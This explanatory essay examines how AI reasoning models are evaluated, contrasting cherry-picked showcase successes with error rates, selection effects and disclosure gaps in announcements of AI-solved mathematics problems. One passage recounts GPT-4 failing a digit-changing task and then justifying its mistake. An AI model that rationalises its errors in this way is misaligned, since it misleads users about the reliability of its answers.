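# Showcase successes and systematic error analysis in the evaluation of reasoning models

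## What a single success shows and what an error rate shows

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often show what a new model can do by publishing examples of its successes, such as a proof, a working program or a striking piece of text, and readers judge the model by them. Here, a showcase case means a successful example that someone chose to publish after seeing the result. Such an example can be genuine and still not show how often the model fails, or on what. Finding that out requires an error rate, which is the share of a defined set of tasks that a model gets wrong under stated conditions.

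Most of the models at issue today are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) to teach all major general-purpose models to do this, and the results are striking where answers are easy to check.

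An attempt is one complete run of a model on one problem, from prompt to final answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. A harness is the code around a model that gives it tools, runs it and collects its answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of an AI agent always tests the model and harness together, so the score does not belong to the model alone. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Once a proof passes, a person only has to check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

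### Existence, rate and generality

When a laboratory publishes a correct solution to one hard problem, readers may conclude that the model can solve this problem (existence), that it usually does (rate), or that it can solve this kind of problem (generality). The example establishes only the first of these.

If a model produced a correct solution, this shows only that its chance of solving that problem, with that harness and budget (the limit on money, time or tokens), is above zero, however often it fails elsewhere. The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the model could have succeeded by luck. A program that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so one right answer to a multiple-choice question shows almost nothing, whereas luck would not produce a long proof that passes Lean's checks. The recent results in research mathematics are closer to the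 proof than to the lucky guess, and Epoch AI, in *About FrontierMath* (2026), describes them as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to the field.

A failure is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a success. When a current model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic advises checking the task before concluding that the model can't do it, because the cause is usually a broken specification or a faulty grader.

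Calculating a success or error rate requires the total number of problems or attempts from which the reported successes came. If a laboratory publishes ten successes, its success rate is 83% if it made 12 attempts but 1% if it made 1,000, even though the ten published solutions could be identical in both cases.

Studying the printed solutions more closely will not reveal how often the model succeeds. Suppose the laboratory runs the model until it has ten successes to print. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this takes 10/*p* attempts on average, which is 12 when *p* is five in six and 1,000 when *p* is one in a hundred. The page shows ten solutions in both cases, so only the number of attempts, which the page omits, gives information about *p*.

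Over the next hundred comparable tasks, a user can expect about 83 correct answers from the first model and about one from the second. A 1% success rate may still be useful if attempts are cheap and a proof checker can reject the failures, but it is close to useless if an expert must spend an afternoon checking each answer. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, for the first situation, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed, for the second.

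Even "ten out of 1,000" is ambiguous. The laboratory might have made one attempt at each of 1,000 problems and solved ten, or 100 attempts at each of ten problems and solved each problem once. Both give a 1% success rate per attempt, but the model solved 1% of the problems in the first case and all of them in the second. A success rate is therefore usable only with a description of the test set-up. For its benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, Epoch AI fixes the problem set, runs each model four times per problem, allows a million tokens of output per run, and lists the tools in the harness (Python, a command line and web search). It includes a solution in the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

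Showing that a model has a general ability takes still more evidence, because it must succeed across a sample that represents the kind of problem in question, and somebody has to define that kind. People tend to skip this step because it is mostly safe to skip with humans. Someone who wins medals at mathematical olympiads can add. Sébastien Bubeck, who tested GPT-4 with colleagues at Microsoft before its release, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that the model could solve olympiad-level problems but could also make elementary-school mistakes when adding two numbers. GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, but Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that a company could hire it. The interviews' designers took for granted that a candidate remembers today what happened yesterday, so they never tested for it. Models have improved enormously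 since then, but the International AI Safety Report of 2026 still described their abilities as "jagged", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

### Where selection enters

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when a process related to the outcome filters the cases one sees. The ten solutions above are an example, since only successes were included. In reports about AI models, this filtering can happen at four points, and it doesn't require bad faith at any of them.

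Whoever chooses the problems a model will try may well favour those that look within reach. This is partly why early AI solutions to Erdős problems were hard to interpret. The Erdős problems are more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the announcement of the pilot version of its benchmark, raises the question of how hard humans had previously tried to solve these problems.

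Someone also decides how many attempts to allow and which scores to report. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) points out that developers have dozens of benchmarks to pick from. They can also pick among versions of a model. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* describes a study of Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking platform. The study found that major companies tested many variants in private and released scores only for the best.

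The last choice is the standard of success, which might be a full solution, a useful step towards one, or a solution that a person repaired. The most important question is whether anyone set the standard before looking at the output. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, argues that people who set no criteria beforehand adapt their expectations to whatever the model produced. The blog post offers anecdotes rather than data, but the mechanism is familiar from other sciences.

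Choosing easier problems and allowing more attempts both raise the reported success rate, and their effects compound. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 5% of the problems in some field when it gets one attempt at each. The laboratory selects the fifth of the problems that look easiest, on each of which the model has a 20% chance, and allows ten attempts per problem. If the attempts are independent, the model will solve 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the selected problems. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 89% cannot work out the 5%.

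Error analysis means examining a representative sample of a model's outputs, classifying the errors and counting each kind. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, includes a small and rather informal example. GPT-2 got 52.66% right on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers looked through the wrong answers and saw that most were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it. They added a crude filter against very common words, which raised accuracy to 63.24% and so removed more than a fifth of the errors. A collection of GPT-2's best outputs, however large, would not have revealed this problem.

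### Showcase reporting before 2025

The same paper contains one of the best-known showcase samples in the field. OpenAI gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued them as a fluent news story with quotes from a biologist. The sample's caption is "Cherry pick of 10 samples".

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement for the general public, also gives the number of tries behind each of its eight samples. Three came on the first try, and the others took 2, 5, 10, 25 and 25. That is 70 tries for eight published texts, a success rate of about 11%. The announcement also says that on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, GPT-2 seemed to produce "reasonable samples about 50% of the time". Both figures can be right, since "reasonable" is presumably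 a lower standard than good enough for the announcement, and the prompts that took 25 tries were strange ones, such as an acceptance speech by John F. Kennedy rebuilt as a robot.

OpenAI did not report the number of prompts. In a footnote, it conceded that its staff had hand-chosen the samples and were "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though they believed the results "not too unrepresentative". Readers can partly check this, because Radford and colleagues also printed unselected completions of randomly drawn texts. In one of these, an army captain born in 1829 "during the Revolution" joins the army in 1836, at about the age of seven. The famous sample contains nonsense too, since its unicorns have four horns each. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the standard is fluency or sense.

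OpenAI also named some kinds of failure, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and fires that burn under water. It didn't report how often they occurred, so the list was not yet an error analysis. Still, it gave readers a good deal more information than they got in the next two cases.

In March 2023 Bubeck and colleagues published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long paper of experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They largely avoided benchmarks, for reasons Bubeck gave on Microsoft Research's podcast. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data, so any published test might have been in it. Google had put a hidden code into its benchmark suite BIG-bench to make such leaks detectable, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. The existing tests were also too easy, and there was no agreed way to score open-ended work such as a film review.

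A single drawing convinced Bubeck. Mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis had left the team wondering whether the answers were somewhere on the internet. One night Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for coding figures in mathematical documents. The result was imperfect but recognisable, with a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck reasoned that nobody would have put a TikZ unicorn online, ran further experiments to confirm it, and concluded that the model "really understands what is a unicorn".

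The drawing is fairly good evidence that the capability exists, because a task with no copy in the training data leaves little room for recall. But understanding is a claim about generality, which one drawing cannot establish. The complaints about benchmarks were fair, but they were reasons to write new tasks and report the result on every one. Abandoning benchmarks altogether left no total number of tasks from which to calculate an error rate.

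The team disclosed weaknesses. Bubeck described asking GPT-4 to change one digit in a sum to alter the result in a given way. The model picked a digit more or less at random, failed, and then justified the mistake. Even so, a critic quoted in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* noted that the researchers themselves called their approach "subjective and informal". Outside experts could not verify the claims or measure the model's success rate, because the version Microsoft tested was not the one available to the public.

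Google's December 2023 video introducing its new model, Gemini, seemed to show the model talking with a person in real time while watching their hands. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video and said the best way to understand the model's capabilities was "to see them in action". A note under the video mentioned reduced delays and shortened outputs, but Gemini had responded to neither voice nor video. Google confirmed to the BBC, for *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, that its staff had used still frames and typed prompts. A spokesperson defended the video, saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that it was meant to show the range of Gemini's capabilities.

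The details of a demonstration determine which task the model performed. In the video, Gemini appears to follow a ball under three moving cups. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post that Google published the same day, shows that the prompt set up a notation for the ball's position ("empty, empty, ball") and worked through two swaps as examples. Gemini then identified a third swap from still images and updated the position correctly. Chen added that the model "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to cause errors, but gave no count. In another scene, Gemini seems to invent a geography game when a map appears on the table, but the BBC pointed out that the prompt contained the rules of the game.

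So the video did not even show that Gemini could do the tasks it depicted. A success proves that a model can do what it actually did, and here Gemini read still images with a good deal of written help. In September 2024, Google agreed to unlist the video after an inquiry by an American advertising watchdog, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The watchdog did not review the claims on their merits, and the video can still be viewed alongside the post that explains how Google made it.

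## What AI laboratories disclose when they announce solved problems

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved several well-known open problems in mathematics, and the public knew of these successes mainly through announcements. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, examined this evidence in a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), the field's largest conference. Most of it, in Tao's words, had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions", and Tao named four shortcomings. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote from the lecture and add a fifth. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems. Together the five points make a convenient checklist:

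1. *Reporting bias.* "Successes are announced and failures are not." Outsiders know how many problems a model solved but not the denominator, which is the number it tried.
2. *Costs.* Announcements often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of computing behind a result.
3. *Human guidance.* The people who run these projects probably know a lot of mathematics. Without their prompts, nobody else can tell how far they steered the model.
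4. *Earlier literature.* Some or all of a solution may already have been in print, and therefore in the model's training data. This is contamination.
5. *Comparison across models.* Nobody systematically gives different models the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to solve them, or whether one current model does better than another.

A laboratory can settle the questions about reporting bias, cost and human guidance from its own logs. Overlap with the literature is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from copying a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way, as much respectable human mathematics also does. Comparing models requires everyone to have access to both the problems and the models, and outsiders cannot run a model that its developer has not released.

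OpenAI has announced mathematical results often enough that its disclosure habits can be traced. The four publications examined here date from November 2025 to October 2026.

### Case studies, one conjecture and ten results

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (November 2025) collects case studies by outside scientists and OpenAI staff, including Bubeck, who had moved there from Microsoft. They cover mathematics, physics, biology and other fields, and include four new mathematical results that the human authors checked. The scientists documented their exchanges with GPT-5 and described where it saved them time and where it fell short.

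Of the four publications, this one is the most open about human guidance, probably because the scientists were writing about collaboration and so had reason to describe their own part. But they chose cases that were instructive, and they did not say how many problems they had tried the model on. The failures they describe occurred in projects that mostly went well. Readers can get some idea from them of how GPT-5 goes wrong, but cannot calculate a success rate.

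The second publication concerns a single problem, the unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that, for *n* points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved this. The company made the discovery while evaluating an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which appeared in August.

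A company that evaluates a model on open problems presumably has a list of them, so it could have said how many others the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the May result among their examples of recent AI successes. They write that nobody has disclosed the full set of problems tried in these projects or published the prompts.

The May result is much less likely to duplicate earlier literature. Bloom has criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, was famous, and mathematicians had written numerous papers on it, so someone would very likely have noticed if a complete solution had been published. Later work also suggests that the result was new, since mathematicians would have had less to build on if the model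 had only repeated something they already knew. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the disproof, including one co-written by Bloom that shows the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

In August, OpenAI published "a selection of ten results", on subjects from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. It did not say how many results or problems it had selected them from. Each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing problem, so the standard of success varied. Bloom groups two of the Erdős problems in this set, numbers 146 and 183, with the unit distance conjecture as famous problems whose solution marked a watershed. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the August results "a big deal".

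OpenAI described the division of labour in general terms. An internal version of Astra, which was then its next major model, generated the mathematical arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI also released the model's narration of how it had approached each problem. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post on the release, describes this narration as a reconstruction based on reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. Such a narration may help a reader follow the proof, but it is weaker evidence about human guidance than the prompts, because an account written afterwards can easily omit false starts and hints.

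In August, OpenAI also gave the cost of its solutions for the first time. The tokens (the chunks of text by which developers measure and bill for a model's work) needed to find all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for Sol, one of its commercial models. Willison took this as the cost of each solution, which would make the total ten times higher, but OpenAI's wording refers to the total. Willison also pointed out that no information had been released on how many problems OpenAI had spent the same amount on without finding a solution.

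That omission could easily matter more than the factor of ten. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the average cost of a solution is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. At $200 per attempt, a solution costs $400 if half the attempts succeed and $10,000 if one in fifty does. OpenAI's $2,000 is compatible with either success rate, because it covers only problems the model solved.

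### The October 2026 release

OpenAI's largest release followed two announcements in September. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated 8 September, presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but for most of these, mathematicians had only the company's statement that a solution existed.

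OpenAI released the 722 papers on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems. None of the three earlier publications had included the number of problems attempted.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the collection within four days for *On mass-produced math* (2026). They report that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 groups and a solution of special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching, whereas a general proof usually needs an argument.

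The best-known paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros from only a thin, narrowing part of that region.

This result stops short of the full hypothesis, so whether it counts as a solved problem depends on whether partial solutions are included. The same is true of a result described in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026), a guide to the release by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. The result is a proof that five colours are too few to colour the plane if no two points exactly one unit apart may share a colour. Mathematicians already knew that the smallest sufficient number was five, six or seven. Six and seven both remain possible, so a strict judge would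 call the problem open, even if a more generous one would call the proof the biggest advance on it in years.

OpenAI warned that the papers were at different stages of verification and that some of those without Lean proofs "could have issues". Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October the company's revision log listed three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs, though they add that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

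The three errors are only those that people had found after four days, presumably in papers that someone had chosen to read, so dividing three by 372 doesn't give a reliable error rate for the results. A proper estimate would require experts to thoroughly check a random sample of the papers without Lean proofs. The Lean proofs leave a smaller gap. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed across the collection that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is quick to check for the zeta function result, because its statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library.

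The papers also depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof on this problem relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate the proof too. The 372 groups are therefore not all independent pieces of evidence, and an early count of errors could rise by several at a time.

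### From 4,000 problems to a success rate

The 372 groups amount to 9.3% of the 4,000 problems. Counting only full solutions, which make up 63% of the groups (about 234), lowers the rate to 5.9%. About 156 groups, or 3.9% of the problems, have complete Lean proofs, though some of these may prove only partial results. Depending on the standard, the model failed on between 90% and 96% of the problems it tried.

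These rates assume that each group corresponds to one problem, but OpenAI's description of the groups does not support that. According to The Express Tribune, a group can contain a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. In Fortnow's guide, 40 groups in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, and one group's title names two conjectures (Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger). A group may therefore answer several of the posed problems, or one problem may have led to several groups. If each of the 722 papers had answered a different posed problem, the rate would be 18%, which is a generous upper limit because some papers only support others. The 9.3% is a reasonable working figure, but the counting is not precise enough to justify the decimal place.

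Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a much higher rate of 45% from what they call OpenAI's "earlier announcement". They cite a post on X by Elliot Glazer for this figure. It most likely comes from the Navier–Stokes announcement, because OpenAI's statement of 21 September, when describing the pace of progress, links to a part of that page about the internal model and open problems. If the 45% corresponds to the "more than 100" problems in that statement, the model would have tried a little over 220 at that stage, but this is a guess.

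The success rate could fall from 45% to 9% in a few weeks without the model getting worse. OpenAI may have started with problems that looked promising and then moved on to a much longer list, or it may have allowed more computing per problem at first. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how OpenAI chose both sets of problems and how much computing it allowed for each. Until then, the 45% is best left out of estimates of the model's performance on open problems in general.

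Another denominator comes from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 of them in the release, or 18%. The two rates do not establish that the model did better on the most important problems than on the rest, which would be a surprising result. Importance is different from difficulty, and the AI systems that ranked the problems may favour well-documented ones, which give a model more material to use.

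OpenAI said that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. As in August, the figure leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. If those used as much computing as the solved ones, the total comes to about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. The true figure could be lower if the model stopped early on hopeless problems, or higher if it used its whole computing budget on each failure. Even at 32 hours, a solution would be cheap by the standards of mathematical research.

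OpenAI also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. This is useful to know because it rules out long conversations in which a mathematician nudges the model towards the answer, but it leaves open how often OpenAI ran each prompt. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function was among the exceptions, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. That paper is the most famous result in the release, and it may be a poor guide to what the other problems required.

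Only ten of the results, under 3% of the groups, include the prompt or a summary of the model's reasoning, and those ten include both. The ten prompts may not be typical in how much mathematics they contain, because a company has an incentive to choose examples that read well.

The table sets the four publications against the checklist. The May entry on human guidance follows Adamczewski and Bloom.

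| | GPT-5 case studies (Nov 2025) | Unit distance (May 2026) | Ten advances (Aug 2026) | Sharing AI progress (Oct 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | No total | No total | No total | About 4,000 |
| Cost | No overall figure | No figure in OpenAI's August account | About $2,000 in tokens, solutions only | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |
| Human guidance | Exchanges documented case by case | Prompts unpublished | Roles described, prompts unpublished | Prompts for ten results |
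| Earlier literature | Discussed in individual cases | Famous open problem | Long-standing open problems | Open problems; OpenAI promises better citations in future |
| Other models on the same problems | No systematic comparison | No systematic comparison | None reported | None reported |

The bottom row is the only one without any progress. Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark partly to fill this gap, by giving five models the same Erdős problems under the same budget. OpenAI could cheaply narrow the gap by running its released models on the 4,000 problems. This would show how much of the October result came from the new model and how much from trying so many problems at once.

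### What the advisory group asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is an independent body of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. After OpenAI's statement of 21 September, AGMAI asked mathematicians how laboratories should release such results and received more than 600 replies. It published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's release.

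If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof and takes responsibility for it, the group says the usual customs apply, such as posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Its new recommendations are for results that nobody yet understands. For each one, the laboratory should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should search the literature for related ideas and cite them even if the model found them independently. It should also provide a formal proof as far as possible and deposit the work in a repository that no AI laboratory controls.

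AGMAI also recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once publish a further document explaining how it chose the problems and "how many other problems of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve". The group does not ask for the failed attempts themselves, which a researcher would need to find out where the reasoning goes wrong.

The words "of comparable difficulty" are sensible because a laboratory could otherwise make its model look worse than it is by including thousands of hopeless problems, or better by including thousands of easy ones. But someone then has to judge the difficulty of problems that nobody has solved. A laboratory that does this after seeing the results may be tempted to classify the problems its model failed on as harder. Publishing the full list of problems would let others judge for themselves.

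OpenAI said that it had drawn on these recommendations, and the October release follows several of them in part. It includes the number of problems tried, an average cost and many Lean proofs, with more to come. But it provides prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, while AGMAI wanted them for every result, and OpenAI put the papers in its own GitHub repository while it looked for a community-hosted alternative. In a statement quoted by The Express Tribune, the advisory group stressed that its advice was not an endorsement of the results.

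OpenAI openly declined one request. AGMAI's first recommendation asked laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot access. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports both this request and the company's reply that it needs to keep evaluating internal models to develop better tools for science.

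The group's main concern was human understanding of mathematics, but its request is also relevant to error rates. If laboratories left famous open problems alone until a model was on sale, outsiders could run the same model on the same problems, count the failures and publish the prompts. But a company can hardly decide whether a model is ready for release without testing it, and OpenAI regards open problems as part of that testing. As a compromise, laboratories could test privately on a list of problems set in advance, so that outsiders could repeat all the tests once the model was released.

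### The case for the laboratories

The best argument in the laboratories' favour is that these are existence results. A correct disproof of the unit distance conjecture settles the question no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. Human mathematicians do not publish their failed attempts either, and nobody thinks less of a theorem for it. If a result has a Lean proof and the formal statement matches the problem, readers can accept it without trusting the company.

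OpenAI solved 9% of 4,000 open research problems. Specialists had failed to solve these problems, and until recently any machine's rate on them would have been close to zero, so it would be absurd to complain that 9% is low. Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive" right after giving the rate.

OpenAI presents the results as evidence about its model as well as about mathematics. In its September statement it wrote about the pace of the model's progress, and in October it wrote of giving scientists "state-of-the-art capabilities". A scientist deciding whether to use the model would want to know how often it succeeds on problems like hers, and what it produces when it fails. She could lose weeks to a wrong proof that looks right. The comparison with human mathematicians is weaker here, because nobody sells access to a mathematician based on one theorem, and colleagues usually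 know a good deal about a mathematician's other work.

The laboratories can also point out that they disclose more than they used to. In May 2026, OpenAI announced one success without saying how many problems it had tried. By October it had published such a count and added cost estimates. Disclosure did not improve steadily, however. The case studies of 2025 documented human guidance more thoroughly than any of the later publications, and OpenAI had already shown in February 2026 that it could publish failures with successes, when it posted its attempts at all ten problems of a test called First Proof. It later conceded in *first proof submissions* (2026) that one attempt it had thought correct was probably wrong.

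Publishing everything takes more work for 4,000 problems than for ten, though most of that work is computer storage, and a list showing which problems the model solved would fit in a spreadsheet. Mathematicians could then see whether the failures cluster in geometry or number theory, or in old or recent problems, and whether the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems were harder than the others or the model missed them by chance.

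## Which problems are tried and which results are heard about

A result on an open problem goes through several stages of selection before the public hears about it. Someone compiles a pool of problems, people choose some of them to try, a model solves a few, someone announces a solution, and the news may or may not spread. OpenAI's 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems show two of these stages for one company. The Erdős problems show more of them, because the pool is public and hobbyists, academics and companies have all worked on it.

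### From the catalogue to the headline

Erdős posed thousands of questions, but Bloom's catalogue contained only 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026, 652 of them open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the catalogued problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other fields, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes. Roughly speaking, "open" means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

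People then choose which problems to try, and nobody keeps a complete record of their attempts. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, started giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that until May 2026 most new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates like them, which surprised him.

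A failed attempt usually produces a wrong proof, which is useful only to someone willing to look for the mistake. Correct proofs can also be missed, because someone has to recognise that they are correct. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets, and he relies on Barreto to help find mathematicians who will. A proof may never be counted as a success if no expert agrees to read it.

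The next filter is the decision to announce a result. In a post of 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) described a "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results", in which a person or company whose model makes no real progress on a problem has little incentive to say so. Companies sometimes mention failures in passing. After OpenAI's August release, its researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post quoted by Zvi that the company had tried "other major problems without success". Brown named the Millennium Prize problems but gave no count.

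Even if someone reports a failure, few people pass it on. Tao's post recommended a new database that records failed attempts as well as successful ones. Press coverage included The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, whose headline mentions the failures only in its second half.

### The file drawer

Journals prefer studies that find an effect, so studies that find nothing tend to stay in the researchers' drawers. Scientists call this the file-drawer problem, a name the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave it in 1979 in *The File Drawer Problem and Tolerance for Null Results*. If an effect doesn't exist, about 5% of studies will still seem to find it at the usual threshold of statistical significance. In the extreme case Rosenthal described, journals publish only those 5%, and the other 95% stay in the drawers.

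Rosenthal's file drawer problem is a useful but imperfect comparison for mathematics. In his extreme case, every published finding is false. In mathematics, unreported failures on other problems distort the success rate, but they cannot make a correct proof wrong.

Failures probably also go unreported more often in tests of reasoning models than in psychology. Researchers who spent months on a failed psychology study have some reason to salvage a paper from it, whereas a failed prompt may cost only a few dollars and be easy to forget.

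Published papers give an idea of how strong the filter is. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself. These papers contained 717 records of named open problems, and 510 of those, or 71%, described the problem as fully resolved. A language model assigned these labels from what the authors wrote, without checking the proofs. Even if every label is right, the 71% covers only problems that people wrote up, and a mathematician whose model got nowhere with a problem usually has no paper to post.

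Some researchers publish their failures along with their successes. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, on 67 problems and published the outcomes in November 2025. The system slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In the same article, Tao described AI's successes in general as scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

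### How a list of successes grows

If a model has the same chance *p* of solving each of *N* problems, it will solve *Np* of them on average. With 700 problems and a 1% chance, that is seven. The actual number is usually between 3 and 12, and the chance of solving none is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. Anyone who runs such a model on the whole list is therefore almost certain to have at least one success to announce, even though the model fails 99% of the time.

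Now suppose that ten groups divide the list and try 70 problems each. A group has a 49% chance of solving nothing, so about half will stay silent. The groups that solve at least one problem will solve 1.4 on average, or 2% of their 70. Even if these groups all honestly report how many problems they tried, a reader who averages their rates will get about double the true rate, because the groups that solved nothing are missing.

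If the number of successes doubles from seven to 14, a new model may have twice the success rate on the same 700 problems, or people may have tried the old model on 1,400 problems. The number of attempts seems to have grown in 2026. Jin and colleagues found that the share of mathematics papers disclosing a substantive contribution from AI rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August. Researchers can also automate the search for problems. The system in *Bolzano* (2026) extracts open questions from papers and tries to answer them, and its developers used it to make 3,800 attempts. A growing list of successes is weak evidence of a better model unless the set of problems tried stays fixed.

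The formula still gives the right average when some problems are easier than others, with *p* as the mean chance. But the mean can be far from the chance of solving a particular problem. Seven expected successes might come from 700 problems with a 1% chance each, or from 14 problems with a 50% chance each and 686 that the model cannot solve at all. If every problem has a 1% chance, another run through the unsolved problems would produce almost seven more successes on average. If only 14 are solvable, it would produce three or four, and after a few more runs the model would probably have solved all 14.

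The evidence from early 2026 favours the uneven case. In *Terence Tao*, an interview that predates the unit distance result, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI had run out of easy Erdős problems, and Tao thought it had. AI had solved several problems unaided over one month, but Tao knew of three separate efforts to run leading models on every problem in the catalogue, and none had produced a further solution by AI alone. If each run had a 1% chance of solving each of the 600 remaining problems, the three runs would be expected to solve about 18.

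Tao has described the 1 to 2% figure in two ways. In the interview, it is a model's success rate "on any given problem". In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, it is the share of open Erdős problems simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. The second description fits the failed runs much better. It also implies that a mathematician who tried the tools on a favourite Erdős problem probably had either a quite good chance of success or almost none, rather than a 1 to 2% chance.

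### Rates on known pools

Nobody has an overall success rate for AI on open problems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explicitly decline to estimate one in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics co-written by Tao. The few existing measurements each cover a particular pool of problems.

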